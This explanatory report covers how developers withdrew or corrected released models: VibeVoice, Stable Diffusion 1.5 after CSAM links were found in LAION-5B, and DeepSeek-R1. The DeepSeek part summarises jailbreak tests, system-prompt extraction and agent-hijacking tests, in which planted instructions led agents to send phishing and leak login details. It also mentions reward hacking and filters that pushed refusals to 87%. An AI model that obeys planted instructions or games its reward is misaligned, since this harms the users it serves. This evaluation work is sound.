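These marks help against accidents more than against fraud. If an honest podcaster forgets to label a recording, it will have a label anyway. A fraudster can cut a spoken label out with ordinary audio software. A watermark is harder to notice and remove, but it protects a victim only if somebody checks the recording, and a person who gets a phone call that seems to be from a relative in trouble is unlikely to do that. If the marks come from the software around the model rather than from the weights, anyone with a copy can also delete that part of the software.

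As a third measure, Microsoft said it logged requests in scrambled form to detect patterns of abuse and planned to publish statistics every quarter. Logging could work for a demo on Microsoft's servers, but it could not cover people who ran VibeVoice on their own machines unless their copies reported back to Microsoft, and the model card doesn't mention any such reporting.

### A notice and its later wording

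On 5 September, eleven days after the release, Microsoft wrote in a notice on the project's GitHub page that it had discovered people using VibeVoice in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". The page may have gone offline a day earlier, when users were already making a backup. In the first version of the notice, which survives in a GitHub user's December copy of the page (ivanrdg, 2025, *VibeVoice*), Microsoft said it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible".

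Microsoft could not have met that condition. It had published the weights, and changing the repository could not stop people who had them from cloning voices. Taken literally, the condition also required Microsoft to prevent people from making background music with the model, which it had listed as an out-of-scope use. VibeVoice sometimes adds music without being asked, and the developers call this "a little easter egg" in their documentation.

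By May 2026 Microsoft had changed the wording. The notice in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) still carries the date 5 September 2025 and gives the same reason, but it now ends with "we have removed the VibeVoice-TTS [text-to-speech] code from this repository". The new sentence describes a step that Microsoft was able to take and had taken, and it no longer suggests that the code would return once misuse had become impossible. It is more honest than the old wording, but a reader who sees only the current page would not know that Microsoft had ever set a condition.

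Microsoft only partly withdrew VibeVoice. It removed the code for running the two speech models and disabled the download of VibeVoice-Large, but its page for the smaller version, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, still offered the full weights in August 2026. Nobody seems to have recorded whether those weights were offline for a time between the withdrawal and then. Microsoft's documentation page *VibeVoice-TTS* has "Disabled due to widespread misuse" in place of the installation instructions, but also links to the smaller model's weights.

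Microsoft has not explained why it treated the two versions differently. The larger one produces steadier speech, so it may be better for impersonation. The code was small, and users had already copied it before Microsoft removed it. Without those copies, the removal would have been an obstacle, since weights are of little use without a program to run them.

Users also re-uploaded VibeVoice-Large. One re-upload, *VibeVoice*, credits an earlier one by another user and links to a community fork of the code, so newcomers can find both the weights and a way to run them. *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, by Bezzam, repackages the larger model for Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software library. In August 2026, 85 model pages on Hugging Face cited the VibeVoice report, but this count overstates the number of copies and derivatives of the withdrawn model because it includes some of Microsoft's own later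 models. Individual copies can also be obscure. The *VibeVoice* re-upload had three downloads in a month.

### A successor with fixed voices

On 3 December 2025, three months after the notice, Microsoft released a smaller model, VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B. It starts producing speech about 300 milliseconds after it receives text, so a chatbot could use it for spoken replies. It supports one speaker at a time and can generate about ten minutes of speech.

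The important change was that users could no longer supply their own recordings as voice prompts. The August models accepted any recording, which the encoder would convert into numbers. For the new model, Microsoft converted a set of voices it had chosen and published only the resulting numbers, leaving out the component that would let users make their own. Microsoft's *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B* calls this component the acoustic tokenizer, but the description of the model still includes a decoder, so the missing part must be the encoder. Microsoft gave two reasons for the change: to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to make the first words come faster. Anyone who wanted a different voice had to ask the team.

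Withholding the encoder is a better safeguard than a disclaimer, which only labels the model's output. To clone a voice, a holder would first have to replace the encoder, which takes skill and work. Microsoft kept the disclaimer and watermark and banned circumventing any safeguard, including watermarks, but no longer listed the logging of requests. Later in December it added voices in nine languages and 11 styles of English, still without releasing the encoder.

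The restriction does not affect the August models. People who had VibeVoice-Large in September still had it in December, with its encoder, and had no reason to switch to the new model if they wanted to clone voices. They would also have lost features by switching, since the new model handles only one speaker and much shorter recordings. Microsoft refers users who need several speakers to the other VibeVoice models.

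The episode did little harm to Microsoft's VibeVoice project. A leading machine-learning conference accepted the paper on the original model for an oral presentation in 2026, and that January Microsoft released a speech-recognition model under the same name. The new model turns speech into text, so it is of little use for impersonation.

### What the withdrawals achieved

Microsoft reacted to WizardLM-2 far faster than to VibeVoice, but copies of both survived. The size of the files helps to explain why reacting within hours was not fast enough. At two bytes per weight, WizardLM-2 8x22B takes up about 282 gigabytes, which would take about two hours to download at 40 megabytes a second, the speed people reported for the LLaMA download script. VibeVoice-1.5B is 5.41 gigabytes and would take a little over two minutes at the same speed. Even if a developer noticed the mistake and acted within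 that time, someone with a faster connection might already have a complete copy.

Microsoft could easily have avoided the problem with WizardLM-2, because it already required the missing test and could have run it before the upload. It didn't need to see the model in use to discover that the test had not been run. The misuse of VibeVoice is a better example of what a developer learns from deployment, though Microsoft had already listed voice cloning as a prohibited use and can hardly have been surprised by the kind of misuse. It may have learned how common the misuse was, or how little its disclaimer and watermark did to discourage it.

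The withdrawals probably reduced casual use. Some people who followed a link from a news article to the official page would have given up when they found no WizardLM-2, or no instructions for VibeVoice, though nobody has measured how many. For WizardLM-2, the publicity also encouraged people to try the model. For VibeVoice, the people Microsoft most wanted to stop had a reason to keep looking, and the smaller model's weights were on Microsoft's own page.

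It is also unclear how much harm there was to prevent. No public report connects WizardLM-2 with a particular injury or crime, and Microsoft withdrew it because a test result was missing, not because the result was bad. Microsoft is the only source for the misuse of VibeVoice. It reported "instances" of misuse in the notice and "widespread misuse" in the documentation, but it did not describe a case, give a number or explain how it found out in either. Misuse of a voice generator may be hard to trace, since victims rarely know which program cloned the voice. Without figures from before and after 5 September, nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether the withdrawal reduced the misuse or only moved it to other copies.

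## Stable Diffusion 1.5: a flaw in the training data of a model already copied

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because of a missing test and VibeVoice because of how people used it. The problem with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, was in its training data. In December 2023 a Stanford researcher reported that a dataset used to train the model contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The dataset's publisher withdrew it and released a cleaned version eight months later. The model disappeared from its official Hugging Face page the week the cleaned version came out, but neither the cleaned dataset nor the model's removal changed the copies people already had.

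### Searching a list of five billion links

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. It was trained on captioned images listed in LAION-5B, a dataset from the nonprofit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network). LAION-5B has more than 5.8 billion entries, each with a caption and a link to an image on the public web. LAION never distributed the images, so anyone training a model had to download them from the linked sites. LAION filtered the entries for illegal content before release and recommended the dataset for research only. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, funded the dataset's development, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

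David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began checking LAION-5B in September 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that another researcher had tipped him off after seeing suspicious keywords in image descriptions. Thiel compared hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the images with those of known abuse imagery (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023). Cryptographic hashes find only exact copies, because changing one byte of a file changes the whole hash, while perceptual hashes such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA can also match resized copies. Thiel also used similarity searches and automatic classifiers, and the study produced many new candidates that outside parties then verified.

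Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view abuse content. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the study covered more than 32 million entries and found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside parties confirmed 1,008. The researchers thought the confirmed number was probably "a significant undercount".

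Multiplying the count by 180 would give a wrong estimate for the whole dataset, even though the 32 million entries are only about half a percent of it. LAION (2024) later compared the whole dataset with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and works to get it removed. With further hashes from Thiel, it found 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008, and estimated that over half of them were dead.

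LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound, which is reasonable for images its partners already knew about, in exactly the form they had recorded. LAION's hashes would miss a resized copy or an image that no organisation had found yet, so nobody has an upper bound for all the abuse imagery in the dataset.

Developers had already been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), and public chats showed that LAION's leaders knew in 2021 that the dataset might contain such images. Thiel could check the dataset only because LAION had published it. Outsiders cannot look for the same problem in training data that a developer keeps private.

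### LAION corrects the dataset

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the study. It complained that it had heard about the findings from the press rather than from Stanford, which had known about the problem for weeks or months. LAION urged users to delete or clean their copies. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added in that day's notice that EU data protection law required immediate deletion of the abuse material (LAION, 2023).

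LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It removed about 65 million entries from one edition, far more than the 2,236 links to suspected abuse imagery, and 176 million from a stricter edition that also leaves out most adult content. Because LAION removed so many, someone with the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete whatever is missing, but cannot tell which deleted entries pointed to suspected abuse imagery (only about one in 29,000 in the first edition). This let LAION publish the correction without also publishing a list of links to illegal images.

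People who had the old dataset had a strong reason to apply the correction. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it.

It also helped that the dataset consisted of links. When a website deletes an abuse image, the link to it stops working in every copy of LAION-5B, even if the holder has never heard of the study. Copies of the image that people have already downloaded remain, but nobody can download it again from the same address. Deleting the image does not change the weights of a model already trained on it.

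### Runway removes the model

Thiel's study also recommended that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without proper safeguards "be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". It called version 1.5 the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery". PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) quotes the recommendation but applies it to all generators trained on LAION-5B.

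The model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway, a New York company that had partnered with Stability AI, removed it on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION announced the cleaned dataset. O'Brien (2024), in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, quotes Runway describing the removal as a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". In that statement, Runway mentioned neither the study nor abuse imagery. The timing suggests a connection, but Runway may simply have been retiring an old model.

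By 7 September a community account on Hugging Face was offering Stable Diffusion 1.5 again. The account listed its interests as "Legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models". In November 2025 its page showed 2.36 million beside the model, apparently the number of downloads over the previous month. If so, this copy had about 240 times the monthly downloads of the best-known WizardLM-2 copy, though many of its downloads may have been automated. Another user's page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes its copy as an archival re-upload of the model that Runway took down.

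Hugging Face could have removed these copies, as it did with LLaMA when Meta asked. But in its statement, Runway talked about retiring its own material and did not ask anyone else to stop distributing the model.

### Why cleaning the data does not clean the model

To train an image generator of this kind, called a diffusion model, the developer adds random noise to a picture, and the model tries to predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. Training software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. If *w*ₜ stands for the weights after step *t*, and *x*ₜ for the images used in the next step, the adjustment in its simplest form is

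*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η∇*L*(*w*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

Here *L* is the error, ∇*L* is the direction in which it rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. When training ends, the developer saves the final weights, and the model no longer needs the images. Deleting an entry from LAION-5B therefore does not change the saved weights.

The developer also cannot simply subtract what a bad image contributed. Each adjustment during training depends on the current weights, which already reflect every earlier image, so leaving one image out would have changed all the later adjustments too. The sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model from the beginning without it. Researchers have also developed methods for removing knowledge from a finished model, but Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has absorbed it. Either approach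 produces a new file, and holders of the old one still have to choose to replace it.

Derivatives retain what the base model learned because fine-tuning starts from its weights. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights for a new task, and there is no reason to expect the adjustments to cancel what the base model learned from particular images. Merging often means averaging the weights of two models, which may dilute what each has learned but does not reliably remove it.

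Somebody who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on nothing but harmless landscape pictures therefore still starts with whatever the base model learned from LAION-5B.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) analysts found 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to the charity's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). For the first half of 2026, the IWF has published a figure only for still images, which Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives as 6,310. The table's 2024 figure for stills is an estimate, obtained by subtraction from the IWF's two-year total of 15,036.

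| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | No figure |

The growth in 2025 came entirely from videos, while still images fell by about a third. The IWF found more stills in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, but this comparison looks more dramatic than it should because 2025 was a low year. The half-year figure is still below the total for 2024. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 12,600 stills, far above the totals for 2024 and 2025.

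These figures count what the charity's analysts found and don't estimate how much exists. Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. Analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggests it, according to Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, so they may have counted some convincing fakes as photographs. AI-generated images made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded in 2025.

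Several open-source video generators came out in 2025 and immediately became popular with offenders, and the IWF writes that their availability "may also have contributed" to the increase in videos.

The evidence on still images is stronger. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models are now the most common tools for creating synthetic CSAM. *Generative ML and CSAM*, by Stanford Internet Observatory and the child safety group Thorn, had described this use before Thiel examined LAION-5B. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) calls the arrival of open-source diffusion models in 2021–2022 a "significant step-change" because people without technical expertise could also misuse them.

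### How much the tainted data explains

Offenders widely use altered open image models, but this does not show that the illegal images in LAION-5B caused much of the abuse material. The IWF's totals do not separate images by the model that made them. A direct test would compare versions of a model trained with and without those images, but it would require deliberately training on illegal material.

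The effect on the total was probably small. The 2,236 links that LAION removed were about one in 2.6 million entries, and Stable Diffusion's developers used only parts of the dataset. Thiel also warns that the abuse images may not have greatly affected the model's output, because a model can combine concepts it has learned separately. A model trained on cleaned data might therefore still be able to produce abuse imagery.

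The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that offenders also train models themselves, often on images of real victims. Cleaning LAION-5B cannot prevent this training, because it happens after the model's release, on computers that neither LAION nor Runway controls.

But according to the study, the illegal images likely influenced the model to some extent, and repeated copies of the same image were a particular problem because they reinforced the likeness of specific victims. The flaw could matter a great deal to those victims even if it barely changed the total amount of abuse imagery.

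Getting back every copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have removed that influence and a tool popular with offenders, but it would not have affected the open video models released in 2025.

### Filtering before training

LAION concluded that even the best current filters cannot guarantee protection on their own, and it now recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web also use hash lists from child protection organisations. These lists catch only known material. The stricter edition of Re-LAION-5B addresses more of the problem, because a model trained on little adult content has less to combine with ordinary pictures of children.

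It is harder to tell how much other developers have changed. Casper and colleagues report that developers commonly block websites with a lot of adult or toxic content, but have no standard way of doing so, and that model documentation often omits how much data they filtered out. Some developers now also filter dangerous knowledge out of language models' training data, with mixed results. In March 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* was still calling for developers to check training data against the foundation's list of more than 3 million hashes.

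The charity also wants the law to require testing of AI systems before release, to ensure that nobody can adapt them to generate CSAM. For open-weight models, such a test would have to include fine-tuning, because even if a developer leaves abuse images out of the training data, someone with the weights can still fine-tune the model on them later.

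## DeepSeek-R1: weak safeguards measured after release

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered almost any harmful request worded to get past its safety training. Outside researchers showed this eleven days after the model's release with a test that cost less than $50, whereas nobody could measure how much the illegal images in Stable Diffusion's training data affected its output. DeepSeek later published a revised model and described filters that other companies could copy, but neither changed the weights that people had downloaded in January 2025.

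### A reasoning model under the MIT licence

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 through its website and an API, and as downloadable weights. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. In mathematics and programming it did about as well as OpenAI's o1, which people could use only through OpenAI's servers. DeepSeek (2025) announced the release with the words "Distill & commercialize freely!" R1's MIT licence lets anyone copy, alter and sell the files and, unlike Meta's Llama licence, does not require users who breach it to delete the model.

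R1 has 671 billion weights, far too many to run on a home computer, so DeepSeek also released six smaller models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. It made them by fine-tuning four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. Training a small model on a large model's answers in this way is called distillation.

DeepSeek trained R1 to refuse unsafe requests. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the company's paper in *Nature*, describes how the developers collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used them to train a second model to score answers for safety. In the final stage of training, R1 earned higher rewards for answers that scored well, but these scores counted in only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. The developers found that with more steps using such scores, a model may learn to get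 high scores without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking.

The six smaller models had no reward-based training. According to a copy of R1's documentation on AlphaNeural, at least one of them, the 8-billion-weight Llama version, started from a foundation model (Llama3.1-8B-Base). It could learn to refuse only from whatever refusals appeared in the 800,000 examples.

### Cisco's fifty prompts

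The first widely reported test came from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, dates it to 31 January. The researchers drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. For each request, a program searched for a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past a model's safeguards. Cisco set the models to give their most predictable answers, and people checked the jailbreaks the program found.

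Cisco's attack success rate is the percentage of the 50 requests for which the program found a working jailbreak. R1's was 100%.

| Model | Attack success rate | Can anyone download the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 96% | Yes |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 86% | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 64% | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 36% | No |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 26% | No |

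Cisco published the comparison as a chart, and some of these figures come from less reliable sources. The Llama and Gemini figures are from HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing*, which also gives Claude 26%. Capacity gives Claude 36%, which must be right because SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* puts every model other than R1 and o1 between 36% and 96%. The GPT-4o figure is the 86% that a reader's comment under Cisco's article gives for "ChatGPT". It is consistent with CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”*, which reports that R1 did not do considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o.

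Llama 3.1 405B resisted only two of Cisco's 50 prompts, a difference from R1 that could easily be chance. Cisco nevertheless wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models, which demonstrated at least partial resistance". Meta had published Llama 3.1 405B six months before R1, so anyone who wanted a large open-weight model with weak refusals could already get one. Most of the marginal risk of releasing R1 therefore came from its better reasoning.

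The 50 requests also varied in seriousness. HarmBench includes copyright violations, and Guo and colleagues later found that R1 did poorly on these. For instance, it wrote out the lyrics of a well-known song. An attack success rate gives song lyrics the same weight as help with a crime. Cisco also counted affirmative answers as successes whether or not their information was correct.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Cisco's test cannot show this, because it compared finished models from different companies that differ in many ways. A comparison with DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model from December 2024, is more informative because V3 and R1 share a foundation model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, and asked whether training a model to reason makes it less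 safe. It also described R1's weakness as unsurprising, since R1 had not had extensive safety training. Both explanations are possible. DeepSeek built R1 from the foundation model and gave it its own short period of safety training, so R1 never had V3's refusals to lose.

Cisco had a commercial interest in the results, since its article recommends that businesses buy "third-party guardrails" and mentions its own product, AI Defense. Independent results would therefore be useful, and the test was cheap enough for anyone to repeat. DeepSeek could also have afforded a similar test before release, having spent computing time worth an estimated $294,000 on training R1 from the foundation model. It may have run one, but the safety results it later published include scores it took from a public leaderboard in April 2025, three months after the weights were released.

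### CAISI tests the downloaded weights

On 30 September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its own evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 (a revised version released on 28 May) and V3.1 (released in August), and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4.

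CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines rather than through DeepSeek's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Its results therefore describe the models as anyone can download them, without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service. TechRepublic says CAISI ran all seven models this way, but that can't be true of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, whose weights are not public.

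NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US reference models. NIST describes R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. TechRepublic gives slightly different figures of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12% for the American ones.

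NIST's summary doesn't give the number of requests behind these percentages. But even if CAISI had tried only 50 requests on each side, the result would be 47 against 4, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance.

CAISI also tested the models as agents carrying out tasks with tools such as email. It defines agent hijacking as planting malicious instructions in data that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on US frontier models. This ratio alone does not show how often agents followed the instructions, since it could mean 60% against 5% or 12% against 1%. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on the user's login details.

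Some people who have copies of R1 will prefer a version that is easy to jailbreak, but nobody wants an assistant that emails their password to a stranger. People who use R1 as an agent therefore have a good reason to replace it if they learn of a better version.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a national victory, calling the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluding that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's choice of comparison models also favoured that message, because it left out Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model that had done almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. But one of the four American models it did include, gpt-oss, also has public weights. If gpt-oss did as well as TechRepublic's range implies, an open-weight model can have stronger refusals than R1.

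CAISI's later reports make it harder to dismiss the centre as reporting only unfavourable findings about Chinese models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in May 2026 it reported that a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, cost less than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks.

### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek's own safety report is the best answer to doubts about Cisco and CAISI, because the company had no interest in making R1 look bad. The long report is in the supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, which was published on 17 September 2025, two weeks before CAISI's evaluation. DeepSeek had let outside reviewers examine its models for the paper, a step that Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes as rare for an AI company.

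Guo and colleagues divided harmful content into 28 types, wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. They then combined questions from this set with jailbreaks chosen at random from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o classified each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and in a sample its labels matched those of human judges more than 95% of the time. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses.

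| Model | Asked directly | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filters | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with DeepSeek's filters | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filters | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with DeepSeek's filters | 8.5% | 4.3% |

DeepSeek, a US government agency and Cisco, which sells security products, all found that jailbreaks worked on R1 or its revised version between 86% and 100% of the time. They used different questions and definitions. Cisco counted the requests for which its program could find a jailbreak, while DeepSeek counted unsafe responses to jailbreaks picked at random. DeepSeek's test should be less demanding, so it is striking that its figure is nearly as high.

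The tables in DeepSeek's report show weaker safety than its conclusions describe. Guo and colleagues rate R1's safety without filters as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. This is fair for questions asked directly, but with a jailbreak R1 gave nearly three times as many unsafe responses as GPT-4o. Without the filters, 28.9% of R1's responses to questions about illegal behaviour were unsafe, the worst result of any model they tested, yet they write that R1 does exceptionally well on these questions. With the filters, the figure was 6.6%.

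They attribute open models' weaker resistance to jailbreaks to the lack of filters when people run them locally. The lack of filters explains part of the difference between R1 and the hosted models, whose results include any filters their providers use. It does not explain why Qwen2.5, another open-weight model, gave about as many unsafe responses as GPT-4o and about a third as many as R1. V3's result also suggests that most of R1's weakness came from how DeepSeek trained it, not from the lack of filters.

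The critique described in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* lists "limited safety evaluations" among the *Nature* paper's problems. The supplement covers a lot, including a test in 50 languages, but DeepSeek wrote the questions and ran the tests itself. The larger limitation is that people and companies deciding whether to use R1 in January did not yet have these figures.

### Filters on the hosted service

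The filters in the table work in two steps. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and eleven safety standards to V3, which checks the answer against the standards. The service can then retract the answer. Against jailbreaks, the filters reduced R1's unsafe responses from 859 per 1,000 to 43.

The filters also made R1 less useful, because the filtered service protected people mostly by refusing to answer. The filters raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 27.3% when DeepSeek asked its test questions directly, and from 1.9% to 87.3% when it used a jailbreak. DeepSeek's scoring treats a refusal as worse than a safe answer to a sensitive question.

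None of this affected copies of the January weights, because the filters run on DeepSeek's servers. But DeepSeek published the instructions it gives V3, and it recommends that other companies offering R1 build a similar system. Those companies' filters could protect many people, since large providers quickly adopted R1. A reader commenting on Cisco's article noted that Nvidia and Amazon were already offering it through their own services.

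It is also unclear whether the filters count as a correction, because DeepSeek does not say when it introduced them. They may have been running on the day of release.

Shortly after the release, researchers got the chatbot hosted on DeepSeek's own servers to reveal its full system prompt. DeepSeek fixed this after they reported it, according to SecurityWeek. The weak refusals that researchers found in R1 were a more serious fault, but DeepSeek could not correct them in copies of the model that other people had downloaded. Dyos reports that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Cisco's results.

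### R1-0528 and the people who had R1

DeepSeek's revised model, R1-0528, replaced the January copies of R1 only where their holders chose to switch. Many probably did so to get a more capable model, whatever they thought of its refusals. In tests by CAISI, R1-0528 solved 44.6% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 25.4% for R1. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, its score was 35.5%, up from 16.7%.

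R1-0528 still complied with 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak in CAISI's test, so it improved on R1 by at most six percentage points. Anyone who replaced R1 with R1-0528 got a model that was about twice as good at the cybersecurity exercises but little better, if at all, at refusing jailbroken requests.

The revision also brought a change unrelated to safety. In December 2025, CAISI described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, based on how often its answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points. Some people who have the older weights would not want this change, and they can keep using the older version for that reason alone.

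DeepSeek did not revise most of the smaller R1 models. Can I Run AI Model, a site for people who run models on their own computers, lists six small versions of R1. Only the 8-billion-weight version is based on R1-0528, and DeepSeek built it on a newer Qwen model instead of Llama. The other five are still the January versions. Anyone who installs the 8-billion-weight model from the list gets the newer one without needing to know about the revision. A default setting can therefore deliver an update to new users, but it does not change copies that people have already downloaded.

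The MIT licence also allows third parties to retrain R1 to refuse more requests or to remove its refusals. A hospital or bank might well prefer a version that refuses more, but it would be a new derivative and would not change the copies released in January.

### Restrictions on the app

Governments restricted DeepSeek's hosted service soon after R1's release. Italy blocked access to the DeepSeek app to protect users' data, and the governor of Texas banned it from government devices, according to headlines in SecurityWeek.

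The restrictions did not affect downloaded copies. Italy imposed its restriction over the handling of data that users sent to DeepSeek, not over the weak safeguards that Cisco and CAISI measured. Running R1 on a home computer sends no data to DeepSeek, so a user in Italy who switched from the blocked app to a local copy would have gained privacy. That user would also have lost DeepSeek's filters for harmful requests, which protect only the hosted service.

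### How many people still use the original

Nobody has published a count of people who still run the January weights. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% after January 2025, to almost eleven times their earlier level. This shows how much R1 did for DeepSeek's popularity, but the figure covers all of the company's models, including R1-0528 and V3.1, and starts from a low base because DeepSeek was much less well known before R1.

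The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. According to CAISI's report on the model, Kimi had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads a month after release as R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. This rough comparison implies that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1. Early downloads show how many copies of a model existed before most of its safety results came out, though some people will have deleted theirs since.

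DeepSeek has not withdrawn the original R1 model, which is still easy to get. Dell's section of Hugging Face, for example, has a page with DeepSeek's model card and links to the January files.

### Whether later open-weight models refuse more

There is little evidence that DeepSeek's own models have become safer. V3.1 came out in August, three months after R1-0528, and was more capable, but NIST still called R1-0528 the company's most secure model. Anyone who always installed the latest version would therefore have switched to a slightly less secure model.

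DeepSeek released V4 in 2026. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro covers capability and cost but not safeguards. CAISI places the model about eight months behind the leading American ones. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, roughly three times R1's score, though CAISI's test conditions may have changed between the two evaluations. There are no comparable figures for V4's refusals.

The clearest sign of improvement comes from another company, Z.ai, based in Beijing. It released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at the time in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI again downloaded the weights and ran them without added filters, but it tested the American models with their providers' filters on, as the public gets them.

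CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 cyber requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks and used the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The test covered only one subject, each request accounts for more than three percentage points, and R1-0528 failed a different test in 2025. But the difference from R1-0528's 94% is large enough to suggest that an open-weight model can now resist common jailbreaks far better than R1 did.

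GLM-5.2 also did well against agent hijacking. CAISI tested it with 31 public attacks, four malicious tasks and three ways of delivering the instructions, and no attack succeeded. When CAISI used a program to develop new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models. This second test was narrow, with one malicious task, one delivery method and five runs.

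CAISI describes GLM-5.2 as "potentially more robust" against both hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models in the comparison, which included DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.2 also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than those models, though many more than the American ones. V4's safeguards therefore seem to have been weaker than the best among open-weight models of its generation, as R1's were weaker than Qwen2.5's in DeepSeek's own test.

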